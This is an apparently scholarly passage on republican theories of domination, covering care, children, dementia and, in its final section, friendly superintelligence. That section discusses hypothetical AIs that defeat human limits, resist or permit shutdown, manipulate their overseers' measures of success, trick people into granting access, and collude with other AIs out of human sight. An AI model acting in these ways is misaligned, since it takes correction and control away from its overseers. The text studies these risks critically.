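Pettit answers that subordination and domination are different complaints. Slavery is wrong in so many ways that it can illustrate either, so he returns to Ibsen's Nora and her husband, Torvald, to separate them. Pettit thinks Kolodny would have to regard Nora's problem as solved if Torvald had only goodwill towards her and even regretted the power the law gave him. People who object only to subordination would then have a much weaker reason to change the law, even though it would still give him that power. They might also have to tell Nora to be more defiant,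 and blame her if she was not.

Pettit overstates this a little. By his own summary, submission alone is enough for subordination, so Torvald could not end Nora's subordination if she still felt grateful to him. Kolodny could also say that a law giving husbands power over wives lowers every wife's standing, whatever her own husband thinks of it. But neither point applies to a power that nobody uses, welcomes, fears or respects, which Pettit still objects to and Kolodny does not.

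### Protectors that are not people

Kolodny thinks subordination can exist only between individual human beings, and that it is a kind of category mistake to say that a person ranks below a collective body. Citizens can still have a complaint against the state's officials, because the state is, "when the robes and badges are stripped away, other people". That complaint loses its force if, among other things, the officials act for impersonal reasons, live under the same rules as everyone else, and must answer to the citizens.

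The same reasoning would apply to a company. A customer can't be inferior to her electricity supplier, but she might be inferior to the executives who decide whom to cut off. Kolodny also requires a genuine relationship between the people involved, however, and an executive may never have heard of her. On his view, she therefore has less to complain of when the company is larger and more impersonal. Pettit's theory does cover her case, because he treats companies as agents that make and carry out plans, and he lists the relationship between corporations and consumers among those in which one side may have unchecked power. On his theory, her supplier dominates her if it can cut her off at will, even if no individual inside it could do so alone.

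The difference is greater with a machine. If people direct it, Kolodny's complaint can be made against them. If nobody does, there is no one for its dependents to rank below, even if it controls their food supply. Some will accept this result because they think being at the mercy of a machine is like being at the mercy of the weather, which is dangerous but not degrading. A republican can disagree if the machine is an agent. Pettit's paper is about people and organisations, but it defines an agent as a system that reliably pursues goals in varying circumstances, guided by its representations of them. That definition does not exclude machines. Pettit also requires a dominating agent to be aware of its power, and it is unclear whether an accurate internal record of what it can do would count as awareness.

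Simpson suggests that machines might one day provide protection that does not come from anybody's will and so does not depend on anybody's permission. This could work only if the machine had no will of its own and nobody could reprogram it. If somebody could reprogram it, its dependents would need that person's goodwill.

The kind of protector matters much less to those who measure freedom by the probability of interference. If a machine's actions count as interference, a 0.001 chance of wrongful eviction reduces a tenant's freedom by the same amount whether a director, a board or a program makes the decision.

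## Carers, children and disabled people: dependents who cannot contest or leave

A tenant who distrusts her landlord can appeal to a tribunal or look for another flat. Contesting power and leaving are the two republican remedies, and both require abilities that some dependents lack. A baby can do neither, and a man with advanced dementia may not know that anyone has made a decision about him. Such people also need more from their protectors than any tenant does, which gives the protectors more power over them.

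### Help on the stairs

Marilyn Friedman, a feminist philosopher, argued in *Pettit's Civic Republicanism and Male Domination* (2008) that nobody can take away a carer's power to harm without taking away her power to help. A woman strong enough to help her mother up the stairs is strong enough to throw her down them. A list of approved tasks would not solve the problem, because carers have to deal with situations that nobody foresaw. Friedman concluded that every caring relationship counts as domination under Pettit's definition, and that suppressing all such power would take a totalitarian state. She thought republicans had an "inadequate grasp of the essential role of dependency relationships in human life".

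Republicans reply that they want to end Helen's impunity without reducing her strength. O'Shea, in *Civic Republican Disability Justice*, points out that a nurse who could infect a wound has much less arbitrary power if a reliable system of review would catch and stop her. The review comes afterwards, so she can still clean the wound. He also denies that republicans must remove all domination whatever the consequences. He doubts, for example, that justice requires an oversight scheme that slightly reduces support workers' chances to impose decisions but requires so much reporting that they help people less. Care can also protect someone from worse domination elsewhere. With Helen's help, for instance, Margaret may be better able to stand up to her bank.

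The reply about review works only if somebody finds out what happened. Margaret could tell her doctor that Helen had pushed her, but a man who cannot speak could not, and his doctor might not be able to tell from a bruise whether he had been pushed or had fallen.

Friedman also complained that republicans have an independent, rational individual in mind. Costa (2013), in *Is Neo-Republicanism Bad for Women?*, defends Pettit's account of domination between individuals against feminist objections, though she thinks his account of domination by the state needs amending. In a passage that Anca Gheaus quotes in *Republican Families?*, Costa distinguishes autonomy, a capacity that a person has to develop, from non-domination, which is only the absence of a certain relationship with other people. A baby has no autonomy, but a society could still ensure that nobody can mistreat the baby with impunity.

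### Garrau's attempt to join the two views

The French philosopher Marie Garrau (2009), in *Le care entre dépendance et domination*, thinks the ethics of care and republicanism need each other. Care ethicists had described how a good carer listens and responds, but not what guarantees that she will. If only her own will restrains her, Garrau says, she is a modern version of the kindly master. Garrau thinks Friedman confused the capacity to interfere with the capacity to interfere arbitrarily. Helen's strength enables her to interfere with Margaret, but whether she can do so arbitrarily depends on how well society protects Margaret.

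To provide that protection, Garrau would add a third person to the relationship. If a daughter does most of the caring, a paid worker should also visit, and if paid staff do most of it, a relative should stay involved. Garrau is wary of relying on punishment because a carer who fears a penalty may become guarded with the person she looks after, or hesitate when she has to act quickly. She prefers what Pettit calls filters, which shape a carer's conduct in advance, such as agreed standards of good care and working conditions that allow carers to meet them.

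Working conditions matter because carers can be dominated too. The people they look after can exploit their conscience by inventing new needs. Many carers rely on a husband for money or earn very little, and they cannot easily strike or resign when someone's life depends on them. Exhausted carers are also more likely to treat people badly, so better working conditions help protect the people in their care.

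Garrau then turns to people with severe mental disabilities or advanced brain disease. Pettit had judged whether an act was arbitrary by whether the person affected could contest it. Taken literally, this test would count all care for these people as domination, because they cannot contest anything. Garrau answers that it matters why someone cannot contest. A slave can protest but nobody has to listen, whereas a man who cannot speak may still have every right to be heard, and his carers should watch more closely for signs of what he wants because he cannot say it. She would support this with special rights, specialised services and a public culture that takes such people seriously.

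Her distinction is a good one, but the vigilance she asks for is a quality of the carer. A republican who accepts the distinction therefore relies partly on the carer's character for protection that external checks were supposed to provide. Garrau accepts this, quoting Pettit's remark that other people's virtue is an indispensable part of a person's protection, and adds that institutions can create and reinforce that virtue. She also thinks non-domination is necessary but not sufficient for a caring society. A focus on non-domination brings care into public debate as a danger to guard against, and may leave out the question of why women do most of it.

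### The woman who wanted someone to hold her hand

Simon Laumann Jørgensen's *Care and its constraints* (2018) begins with a woman who was lonely and afraid of dying. She rang the municipal social care office and asked for someone to come and hold her hand. The office refused because hand-holding was not a registered public service, and she died that night.

She complained that nobody came, which is hard to express as a complaint about anyone's unchecked power. Jørgensen, a political theorist, traces the difficulty to the limits Pettit sets on what citizens can demand from one another. On Pettit's view, the state should give everyone enough protection and resources for non-domination, and no more. Affection remains a gift, so the state can protect the woman's freedom to spend her last evening with willing friends but does not have to provide them.

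Several of Pettit's conditions for a basic liberty exclude hand-holding, though a wheelchair easily meets them. Everyone must be able to exercise the liberty at the same time, and we cannot all have somebody sitting at our bedside at once. A person must also be able to exercise it without anyone else's voluntary cooperation, given some basic help from common resources. That help must not make her dependent on any particular person or agency.

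Jørgensen argues that Pettit's conditions seem reasonable only because he has already restricted his theory to able-minded adults. People take turns needing and giving care over a lifetime. We are not all babies or dying at the same time, so there are usually enough healthy adults to sit with those who need it. A public service could provide this care reliably by employing professionals to comfort any client in distress, whether or not they were fond of her. Jørgensen expects a theory with Pettit's conditions to favour care robots, because a robot is less likely to dominate anyone.

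Pettit openly restricts his account to people who, in words O'Shea quotes, are "adult and able-minded" and who can play an informed part in shaping what the state does. O'Shea thinks this standard must be low enough for most people with mental health problems or cognitive disabilities to meet, but he still considers the lack of an account for people who do not meet it a significant gap.

A republican could say that the woman had a claim to compassion, which a theory of freedom was never meant to cover. That is a fair defence of the definition of freedom, but it is less help to anyone who thinks non-domination is all a state owes its citizens, an idea Pettit once called "congenial".

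### Why some power over children has to stay unchecked

Children are the most obvious case of people who can neither contest nor leave, yet republicans had written little about them before Gheaus (2021) applied the theory to parents in *Child-rearing With Minimal Domination*. She rejects tests of unchecked power based on control or public rules, because small children cannot control what their parents do or understand the rules their parents have to follow. She uses the interests test instead, on which parents dominate a child if they can act against the child's interests with impunity.

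The parents' view of those interests cannot settle the matter, and neither can the child's, since a child may want a fifth ice cream and see no point in school. Gheaus therefore begins with what is objectively good for the child and gives more weight to the child's own judgement as it matures. She counts becoming autonomous and making the decisions they are ready for among a child's interests. For adults, the interests test looked too easy to pass because it allowed a stranger to look after Clara's interests without her knowledge. That objection is weaker for a baby, who has to rely on other people's judgement anyway.

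By this test, parents have more power than their children need them to have. In many places they are allowed to circumcise a son to preserve their culture or refuse vaccinations that would benefit a child. They can also dismiss a nanny whom the child loves and forbid her to visit. Gheaus would remove powers like these. Ideally she would also give custody only to the adults who would serve the child best, but she sees serious obstacles to licensing parents. Experts disagree about what good parenting is, and taking children from parents they already love could greatly harm the children.

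Even after these reforms, parents would keep some power that nobody checks. Gheaus's argument for this runs roughly as follows.

1. Children need close and lasting relationships with the adults who bring them up.
2. Adults who share their lives with a child make countless decisions that affect them both, often without time to think about whose interests each one serves.
3. Constant monitoring by outsiders would destroy the closeness, and so would parents' constant monitoring of themselves.
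4. So parents need some power that they could use against the child's interests with impunity.
5. Such power is domination, even if they never use it badly.
6. Removing it would cost children more than it gained them, so this much domination is justified, though it is still regrettable.

Suppose Maya is six, and her father takes her to a football match he wants to see, although a swimming lesson would have done her more good. An adult friend could agree to take turns choosing what to do, but Maya is too young to make that bargain, so her father has to represent both sides. If he had to justify every Saturday to an inspector, they would hardly have a family life, but without an inspector nobody will notice if he never gives her a turn.

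Step 3 shows that parents need some privacy, but not how much. A yearly visit to a doctor, for example, doesn't ruin a child's relationship with their mother. But part of the argument holds however much monitoring there is. Gheaus thinks that being close to someone includes being open to emotional harm from them, and no tribunal could protect Maya from a father who was cold to her at breakfast. Adults run the same risk with friends and lovers, but unlike Maya, they can leave if it goes badly.

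Some republicans would avoid step 5 by trusting parents' virtue. Gheaus rejects this because republicans don't accept virtue as a check anywhere else, and because evidence of abuse and neglect suggests that it often fails. In *Republican Children*, Brooks (2024) avoids step 5 by arguing that parental authority is not arbitrary if it aims at the child's future independence, interferes less as the child grows up, and stays within limits that are subject to public reasoning. Parents can then make different choices, such as whether to raise a child as a vegetarian, without dominating anyone.

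Brooks gives a plausible account of when parental authority is legitimate, but Gheaus asks what a parent could do unchecked at home. If nobody can see whether the parent stays within the limits of legitimate authority, restraint is still up to the parent, so Gheaus's description fits the republican definition of domination better.

### Several carers who cannot exclude one another

Pettit observed in 1996 that the only doctor or police officer around has power over everyone who may need help. Gheaus argues that parents are in a similar position because they can keep other adults away from their child. She calls this a monopoly of care, and would end it by giving every child lasting relationships with several adults, none of whom could exclude the others except for the child's own sake.

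Some of these adults might work in day care centres that all young children had to attend. Others might be secular godparents, who would not live with the child but would have a duty to provide another source of care. A schoolchild could choose to visit a museum with her teacher on a Sunday morning when her parents wanted her to play sports with them. A teenager on bad terms with his parents could ask another of his carers for a place to stay.

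This would give children a limited form of both republican remedies, leaving and contesting. Maya still could not leave adult care altogether, but she could temporarily leave one adult for another. If she objected to something at home, she could tell someone who knew her well and whom her parents could not send away.

Several adults are also more likely than one to notice when something is wrong. Suppose each adult who sees Maya regularly has a 0.4 chance of noticing serious neglect within a year. If there are three, and each notices independently of the others, the chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.6³, or about 0.78. The extra adults may add very little if her parents can dismiss anyone who begins to ask questions. More adults will also raise more false alarms. If each has a 0.02 chance of wrongly suspecting good parents, the chance that at least one of the three does is about 0.06.

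The main objection is that children need one or two parents who are clearly in charge. With more, the adults may quarrel, the child may not attach securely to anyone, and each adult may care less because they expect someone else to step in. Gheaus replies that children in extended families often form close bonds with several adults. Friends and siblings love one another without demanding exclusivity, and society lets divorced couples keep raising children together even though they are probably more likely than most to disagree. At present, other adults have a reason not to become attached to a child, because the parents can end the relationship whenever they like. She also cites research suggesting that children are safer on average in formal child care than at home.

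These replies make the proposal credible but do not settle the matter. Day care staff look after children for part of the day in front of colleagues, so their safety record is weak evidence of how safe children would be alone with godparents. Gheaus says she cannot discuss the empirical claims in detail. She adds that children have a right to adequate care rather than the best possible care, so republicans could accept some loss of well-being above that level in return for less domination.

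The exception for the child's own sake raises a further difficulty. Suppose Maya's mother distrusts Maya's godfather but can prove nothing. At present she can stop the visits. Under the reform she would have to persuade an official first, and if her suspicion were right, Maya would be in danger until she did. Gheaus notes that most adults whom parents want to exclude are allowed to bring up children of their own, so they have not been judged harmful. But harmful adults often go undetected. The reform would prevent parents from isolating a child, but would also make them slower to protect a child from harm. How good this trade-off is depends on how quickly officials act and how well they vet the other carers, which Gheaus leaves largely open. She also leaves for later work where enough willing adults would come from.

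### Micro-domination

Many adults in residential care can speak but have nobody to appeal to about most of what happens to them. O'Shea, in *Disability and Domination*, calls this "micro-domination". Other people can arbitrarily impose decisions on a person that are each too minor to take to a court or tribunal but together have a major effect on that person's life.

O'Shea quotes Darby Penney, who had been a psychiatric patient on and off for years. She said most of the interference she experienced concerned when patients ate, when they could use the telephone, whom they could associate with and how they spent their time. In research on people with cognitive disabilities, some residents said they were at the mercy of staff moods. If staff decide a dozen matters like mealtimes and telephone use for a resident each day, they make more than 4,000 decisions a year that no tribunal would hear.

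O'Shea defends applying a theory of political freedom to matters as small as using the telephone. Many small powers can threaten a person's freedom as much as a few large ones, he argues, and people who live in institutions have so little else to decide that small choices come to matter more. A kind night nurse who always lets residents ring their sisters does not remove this threat, because they still need her permission.

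More rules would help only up to a point. A home could post fixed telephone hours so that residents knew when they could use the phone. But O'Shea warns that detailed rules also stop experienced staff from using their judgement. A nurse who kept strictly to those hours would have to refuse to let a resident call outside them, even if the resident's sister had just gone into hospital. O'Shea therefore suggests regular meetings in each institution where residents could discuss its routines and challenge decisions that seemed arbitrary.

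O'Shea argues that most people with impaired judgement can be dominated, because they can make choices, even if not always competent ones. This is a reply to critics who might say that such people cannot make the choices that republicans want to protect. Staff may sometimes be right to override a choice, but they should not be able to do so at will.

### A woman with dementia and a busy road

One of O'Shea's examples is a woman with early-onset dementia who walks out of her nursing home and is nearly run over. The staff ask for authority to stop her leaving again. Republicans can accept that authority under proper checks, though they can regard paternalism as a separate harm. O'Shea lists the checks he thinks her case needs. They require different things of her, some of which she will become less able to do as her illness progresses.

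| Safeguard | What she has to be able to do | How it works once her dementia is advanced |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Staff work out her interests by a lawful process that is common knowledge | Nothing | Much as before |
| The process reflects the voices of other people with dementia | Nothing | Much as before, though their wishes may differ from hers |
| Staff encourage her to say what she thinks is good for her | Express a preference, in words or some other way | Only as well as staff can read her behaviour |
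| She can start a review inside the home | Know about the decision and believe that she may object | Only if someone else starts it |
| A judge rules on serious restrictions of her movement | Nothing, if the home has to apply | Much as before, though the judge may hear mostly from staff |

She may be unable to start a review long before her dementia is advanced. To complain, people have to believe that their opinion counts, and O'Shea thinks people in care often learn that it doesn't. One former psychiatric patient he quotes said that being labelled and treated only confirmed to her that she was worthless. Another said that the patients' own suspicion that they were inferior sustained a hierarchy stretching from the psychiatrist's consulting room to the bedtime queue for bread and jam. The US National Council on Disability found that many people with psychiatric disabilities become resigned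 after years of being ignored and stop protesting openly.

A home with an excellent complaints procedure may receive no complaints because its residents have given up, and its managers may sincerely mistake the silence for satisfaction.

Some republicans expect more from contestation. De Wispelaere and Casassas (2014), in *A life of one's own*, propose a right of democratic contestation for disabled people, alongside rights to take part in social life and to contribute to it. O'Shea objects that a person who complains to a panel of professionals is still a supplicant. The panel then acts for her, which he calls usurpation, and she gets no practice acting for herself. If this happens often enough, people lose the skills and confidence they need to complain again.

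He would put people with psychological disabilities on mental health tribunals and give organisations they run real power over policy. He also recommends that they educate one another through their own media, and that everyone receive an unconditional basic income, so that fewer of them have to stay with a relative or partner for money. Penney and people like her could do a lot with these powers. The woman from the nursing home would benefit indirectly, from rules written by people who had some idea of what her life was like, but she would still need someone to use them for her.

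### Who checks the proxy?

Suppose her son now speaks for her. He thinks the home is right to keep the doors locked. A care assistant could take her for a walk every afternoon, but the money would come out of her savings, which he expects to inherit. He may be a devoted son and still find it easy to believe that she is happier indoors.

The son is a proxy, someone with authority to decide or complain on another person's behalf. Appointing him gives the woman a way to challenge the home, but she then depends on him to use it. Adding a second proxy to watch the first would not solve this, just as a supervisor for the secret judge would not have helped Clara.

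Before appointing a proxy, the home could ask whether she needs one. Disability campaigners have pressed for supported decision-making, in which a helper explains the choice, gives the person time and works out what she is saying, but leaves the decision to her. This fits O'Shea's warning against usurpation. Even if she cannot discuss her finances, she may still be able to show, by going to the door every day at three, that she wants to go out. But her helper chooses which options to explain and interprets her gestures. His influence can be as great as a proxy's and harder to see, because the home will record the decision as hers.

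Gheaus wrote about children's carers, but her proposal also suggests a way to limit proxies. Several people, perhaps the resident's son, an old friend and an independent advocate, could each have the right to ask for a review, and none could withdraw another's request or stop another's visits. The right would let them question what the home does but not run her life, so a proxy who misused it could waste people's time but could not lock her in. None of them should gain from the decision under review, which would at least prevent the son from having the only say about her savings. Nobody would be the final supervisor, because each could bring the others' conduct before the tribunal.

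This would catch a lazy or selfish proxy, but it would be much less likely to catch a mistake that everyone shared. If her son, her friend and her advocate all believe that she enjoys the television, she may spend years in front of it. None of them will think to ask for a review, and she, the only person who could correct them, cannot tell them. Regularly offering her something else and noting how she reacts would protect her from this better than another proxy would.

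### Where neither remedy is available

Some republican demands apply whatever the dependent's abilities. Republicans can object to any power over a dependent that her care does not require. The staff may need to stop the woman from walking into traffic, but they do not need to decide whether she may ring her sister. Republicans can also insist that nobody be able to cut a dependent off from everyone else, and that outsiders review her care at fixed intervals rather than wait for a complaint she may be unable to make.

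They can also ask why she cannot complain or leave. Garrau's distinction matters here because either illness or the home may have silenced her. In the home's records, a resident who stopped asking to use the telephone after fifty refusals may look just like one who does not want to call anyone. If the home made her give up, it cannot use her passivity to justify deciding everything for her. Similarly, parents and carers should hand over decisions as soon as the dependent can make them, even if they would go on deciding well.

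Meeting these demands would still leave a nurse alone at night with a man who cannot speak, and for much of that night he would depend on her character. Care ethicists are right about that dependence, but republicans can still say that he is subject to her will. Gheaus calls the domination that remains in such relationships justified but regrettable. So if somebody finds a way to check on him without spoiling the relationship or taking the nurse away from her work, the home should adopt it, even if she has never treated anyone badly.

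## Superintelligent AI that would be friendly, 2023 to 2026

Inspectors of a care home have some chance of finding out if a nurse, alone at night, mistreats a man who cannot speak, because she is no cleverer than they are. Nobody could inspect a superintelligence in that way, because it is by definition an AI far more capable than any human in virtually every field. Some researchers fear that it would kill people or take control of them, and many of them hope to make it friendly, or reliably well disposed to humans. In 2023 the philosopher Robert Sparrow argued that this would not be enough, because humans living under a friendly superintelligence would be like the pets of kind owners.

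Sparrow took the comparison with pets from Marvin Minsky, a founder of AI research, who said in 1970 that if we were lucky, computers might "decide to keep us as pets". Some people like the idea. *Freedom, AI and God* (Luck 2024) quotes Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak as saying that we want to be the family pet. Sparrow answers that even a dog with the run of the house can roam only because its owner lets it.

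Luck uses the example of an aeroplane flight to explain why it matters whether Sparrow is right about this outcome, which may be the best one available. Most passengers accept a small risk of a crash because the plane will probably get them where they want to go. If the best they could hope for was a hijacking that everyone survived, they would stay at home whatever the odds of a crash, unless staying at home was even worse.

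### Sparrow's answers to three proposals

Sparrow's argument adds one assumption to the objection to the kindly master, which is that a superintelligence could defeat any human attempt to limit its power. He takes this view from writers on AI risk such as Nick Bostrom. If this is right, only the superintelligence's own wishes would stop it from harming people, and making it friendly would change those wishes but leave its power unchecked.

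Suppose a friendly AI runs a country's power stations, hospitals and food supply, and the people of a valley vote to build a dam. One proposal is that the AI should interfere only when this is in people's interests. It stops the dam because it has correctly worked out that the wall would burst within forty years. Sparrow answers that a benevolent dictator is still a dictator, and in this case the people of the valley can build only what the AI allows.

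Another proposal, which Sparrow connects with the computer scientist Stuart Russell, is that the AI should ask people what they want and help them get it. In the valley, it would hold meetings, listen to the objections and let the dam go ahead with a thicker wall. Sparrow partly agrees, since people can use AI as a tool for their own purposes. But he says that power over free people must be "hostage to reason". Its holders must justify their actions in terms the people accept, and people who remain unconvinced must be able to stop them, in the last resort by overthrowing them. Nobody could overthrow a superintelligence, so the valley would get its dam only because the AI chose to listen, just as Ruth wins before Mrs Okafor's hand-picked panel only when Mrs Okafor lets her.

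The last proposal is to build the AI so that it can never want to harm people. Sparrow concedes that such a guarantee pushes republican intuitions to their limits. He still thinks the AI would dominate us, because it could still harm us if it wanted to. Freedom would require an AI that could not act against human interests.

### "Would not" and "could not"

Under his rule about internal checks, Pettit would accept that a phobia of signing letters takes away George's power to stop his niece Clara's money, but not that fondness for her does. One way to tell the cases apart is to ask what would happen if George tried to stop the money. He would fail if he had the phobia, but succeed if only fondness had been holding him back. On this test, an AI that is unable to want to harm people resembles the fond George, since it would succeed if it tried to harm them.

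The test is less convincing for the AI, however. Fond uncles sometimes quarrel with their nieces, so "if George tried" describes something that could happen. If designers had made it impossible for the AI to want to harm anyone, nothing could lead it to try. A republican who insists that the people of the valley are still at its mercy therefore has to appeal to a situation that cannot arise. Sparrow seems to accept this, because he says that if an AI could not act against our interests, this would presumably be because its design stopped it from ever wanting to.

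The last proposal would work if anybody could carry it out, but Sparrow doubts that anybody could. It is also unclear what evidence would show that they had. Twenty years of perfect behaviour would show only that the AI had not wanted to harm anyone so far. To show that it never could, somebody would have to understand its design well enough to predict what it would want in every situation, including situations it had created. Without that understanding, they could claim only that it would not harm anyone.

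Sparrow also wonders whether a machine with such limits on its desires would be an agent, and therefore whether it would be truly intelligent. Luck replies that you presumably cannot form a desire to torture an innocent child for fun, and you are still an agent. This is a good reply, but the machine's inability to form certain desires still gives nobody a check on its power. Hospitals supervise even the nurses who could never want to hurt a child, because nobody can be certain which nurses those are. If the machine were not an agent, it could not dominate anyone on Pettit's definition, but it would be a very powerful tool, and people would have to worry about whoever was using it.

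Someone also has to decide what counts as harm. Suppose the designers fix the AI's motives so that it never wants anyone to risk drowning. Two generations later, people in the valley want to go white-water rafting, but the AI keeps closing the river to protect them. Nobody can alter the AI, so they have to live by the decision of engineers who died before they were born. Sparrow similarly warns that a machine with locked-in motives may have a fixed idea of our interests that differs from our own.

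If someone can alter the AI, people will depend on that person. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2025), in *Misalignment or misuse?*, call an AI aligned, in a narrow technical sense, if it tries to do what its designers or users want. They argue that a few people who controlled an aligned AI superior to everyone else could take control of humanity, perhaps covertly or by manipulating populations into accepting them as leaders. They find it plausible that no human can be trusted with that much power. A friendly AI is supposed to care about humans in general, but an owner who could rewrite its motives could make it care only about the owner.

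| What the AI is like | How people could lose its protection | Whose will they live under |
| --- | --- | --- |
| It has no wish to harm anyone | Its wishes change | The AI's |
| It cannot form such a wish, and nobody can alter it | The designers made a mistake | Largely the designers', who decided what counts as harm |
| It cannot form such a wish unless its owner alters it | The owner alters it | The owner's |
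| It cannot form such a wish unless the people it protects vote to alter it | They vote to alter it | Their own, if they understand what they are voting on |

Only the arrangement in the last row resembles the one between Andrea and Bob, who keeps the keys to her alcohol cupboard on terms she set and can change.

### Luck on God and the best amount of freedom

Luck argues that Sparrow's reasons apply just as well to God, though he does not defend any of the three proposals. This God is at least as powerful, knowledgeable and good as the friendly AI, but need not belong to any particular religion and may never have intervened in the world. Such a God would mean well, and might even consult people before doing something as drastic as flooding the world, but people still could not overthrow God or look God in the eye as an equal. So anyone who accepts Sparrow's argument should apparently hope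 that God does not exist. Luck expects this to trouble people who would like God to exist, whether or not they believe that God does.

A republican could accept the conclusion, since many believers call themselves God's servants without meaning it as a complaint. The parallel is also incomplete, because nobody is deciding whether to create God, whereas a friendly AI would exist only if some people built it, possibly without asking everyone else. Someone could be glad to discover that a perfectly good ruler had always existed and still object to their neighbours appointing one.

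Luck also quotes Pettit's remark in his 1997 book that perhaps only god-like or machine-like creatures could sustain the republic he had described. Luck suggests that Pettit's intuitions may therefore conflict with Sparrow's. But Pettit's republic places checks on its officials, so the remark implies at most that such creatures would make good officials under those checks.

Luck's main argument against Sparrow is a story with two endings. A friendly AI helps humanity develop technologies that make people decadent and fearful. To protect their luxury, they decide to attack every alien civilisation that has a superintelligence or is close to having one. In one ending, the AI cannot act against human interests, and humanity destroys or dominates all other sentient life. In the other, the AI can, and it stops the attack.

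Luck thinks the second ending is plainly better. He infers that we should want what he calls optimal freedom rather than the greatest possible freedom. Optimal freedom is as much freedom as we can have while a suitably good agent remains able to interfere when interfering is right. He thinks that preventing an injustice is not enough to make interference right, because the good it does must be weighed against people's loss of freedom. On his view, stopping a parent from burning his child with a cigarette justifies compromising the parent's freedom, but stopping him from scolding the child a little too harshly does not.

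Luck accepts that a friendly AI would dominate us and make us less free. He rejects only the premise that we should want to be completely free, so he and Sparrow disagree about how bad the domination would be. He is not confident that a friendly AI would be the right kind of agent to have such power, but he holds that if it were, the loss of freedom would not make its existence bad.

Republicans can agree with much of this. Pettit allows that freedom may not be the only value, and in the first ending humanity has unchecked power over the aliens, so someone who cares about domination has a reason to want the attack stopped. But the AI needed only enough power to stop the attack, not the power to decide whether a valley could have a dam. Luck could reply that a machine able to prevent an interstellar war could also stop a dam, which is probably true. In that case people would have to depend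 on it for everything in order to be protected from their own worst decisions. That might be worth it if they were likely to commit an atrocity and the AI was very unlikely to misjudge one. Luck's story has no ending in which the AI mistakes something good for an atrocity and nobody can correct it.

Luck finds support in Gheaus's argument that parents should keep some unchecked power over their children. He admits that children are vulnerable in ways that adults are not, and he uses the comparison only to show that domination is sometimes permissible. The comparison does show that, but it gives little reason to think that domination by an AI would be permissible. Six-year-old Maya needs adults to bring her up, and constantly monitoring them would spoil their relationship with her. She will also take over her own decisions within about twelve years, and until then a teacher or doctor may notice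 if something is wrong at home. Adults have managed so far without a superintelligent protector and would not grow up to be its equals, and no outsider of comparable ability would be watching it.

In Kittay's terms, our dependence would come from social arrangements rather than the human condition. The comparison with parents would be closer if people came to need protection that only a friendly superintelligence could give, for example from a hostile one that somebody had already built. Gheaus's reasoning might then justify accepting the friendly one, provided it had no more power than it needed to protect them.

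### Rost on contesting a superior mind

Republicans usually respond to a dominating institution by reforming it. Tony Rost's *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance* (2026) argues that this response presupposes what he calls cognitive comparability, a rough similarity between the minds of those who govern and those they govern. Rost tests the idea on an arrangement that seems to include most of what a republican would ask for. In it, a superintelligence has authority over a single matter, such as checking whether countries comply with a treaty. Human institutions can suspend or dissolve it, and its authority lapses unless they regularly renew it. Rost also assumes that it is at least trying to do its job.

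Rost compares this with a central bank. Legislators do not set interest rates, but with the help of their own economists they can see whether inflation is on target. They can also question the bank's leaders and replace them, even if the bank explains itself badly. Rost argues that these checks would all weaken together with a superintelligence, because each requires overseers who can judge how well the system is doing.

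Suppose the AI forbids the dam, and the valley appeals to a tribunal with the legal power to overrule it. Nobody on the tribunal can check the AI's calculation in the way Ruth could check whether her customers' cars had blocked the fire exit on three particular Saturdays. Rost distinguishes two possible reasons. The calculation may be hidden, in which case researchers may find ways to reveal it, or it may be too difficult for a human mind even when every step is visible. The tribunal could look at the AI's past record instead, but nobody will ever find out whether the forbidden dam would have burst, and an AI that understands the tribunal's measures of success better than the tribunal does can also influence them.

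Reformers can replace officials, restructure oversight or narrow a mandate. But Rost writes that this prescription "loses its target" when the gap in ability is itself the source of domination. He concludes that republicans would need a new theory of non-domination, because better institutions would not solve the problem.

Rost considers the objection that he built this result into his tests by drawing them from theories that assume comparable minds. He answers that the tests give mixed results for existing institutions, and that central banks, for example, largely pass the accountability test. This answer is weak, because a test can distinguish between human institutions and still be impossible for any superintelligence to pass. He also says that the failure reveals an assumption political theorists never had to state because it had always been true. This answer is better, but it leaves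 open whether theorists should give up the assumption or refuse to be governed by anything that violates it.

Greater ability also does not by itself give an AI power over people. An AI that can only answer questions cannot close a river, however intelligent it is. Reformers could therefore focus on what the AI is connected to and who must agree before it acts. This reply fails if a superintelligence could persuade or trick people into giving it whatever access it lacked. So Rost's conclusion, like Sparrow's, depends on how much power an AI could gain through intelligence alone.

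People can sometimes contest a decision without following the reasoning behind it. For example, people who could not design a dam can see that it leaks. Rost suggests restricting such an AI to matters in which people can judge the results. This would help people notice faults such as leaks, but not assess dams that the AI never allows anyone to build.

The woman with dementia cannot follow her nursing home's reasons for locking the door, but a judge can follow them for her. People who depended on a superintelligence could not follow its reasons either, and they would have no human judge comparable to it in ability.

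### Switching it off

The most obvious check is an off switch. AI safety researchers call an AI corrigible if it cooperates when people correct it or shut it down. Rost describes several ways a superintelligence might be corrigible. It might value human control, or conclude that it governs better if people trust it. Its design might make resistance impossible, though nobody has shown how to do this for a system that capable. Or it might be too weak to resist, which contradicts the assumption that it is superintelligent.

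An AI that accepts shutdown because it values human control resembles a master who would free any slave who asked. People would be much safer with such an AI than with one that resisted, but they could switch it off only while it was willing to let them. A republican would count the off switch as a check only if it worked even against the AI's will.

Rost's historical parallel is the Roman dictator, whom the Senate could appoint in an emergency for no more than six months. Cincinnatus took the office in 458 BC, resolved the crisis in sixteen days and resigned at once. He may have had an excellent character, but he also lived among people who expected him to step down and could punish him if he refused.

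Even if people can switch off an AI, doing so may be too dangerous. If the AI runs the hospitals and the food supply, turning it off for a month might kill more people than any mistake it was likely to make. The people who depend on it would be like a tenant whose only alternative is the street, and the AI could treat them much worse before they would be better off without it. They could improve their position by keeping the hospitals able to run without the AI, but they would have to start before everyone who knew how had retired. They would also have to decide who controlled the switch, since that person would have power over everyone who depended on the AI.

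### Several AIs

Rost analyses a single superintelligence, but thinks that several with different objectives might check one another. One of them could do for the valley what the judge does for the woman with dementia, by finding the mistake in the calculation about the dam and explaining it to a tribunal that could not have found it unaided.

How much this would help depends on how independent the AIs' errors are. Suppose three AIs watch a fourth, and each has a 0.1 chance of missing a harmful plan. If their errors are independent, the chance that all three miss it is 0.1³, or 0.001. But suppose one harmful plan in twenty falls into a blind spot that all three share, perhaps because they were trained on much the same data. The chance that all three miss it is then at least 0.05, or fifty times as high, even though each AI still has a 0.1 chance of missing it.

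The AIs might also join forces. Lovett and Pettit answered Simpson by pointing out how hard and risky it is for people to agree on a plan to overpower someone. AIs that could exchange thousands of messages a second might agree on one before anyone noticed, and people would then depend on the goodwill of a group instead of a single protector.

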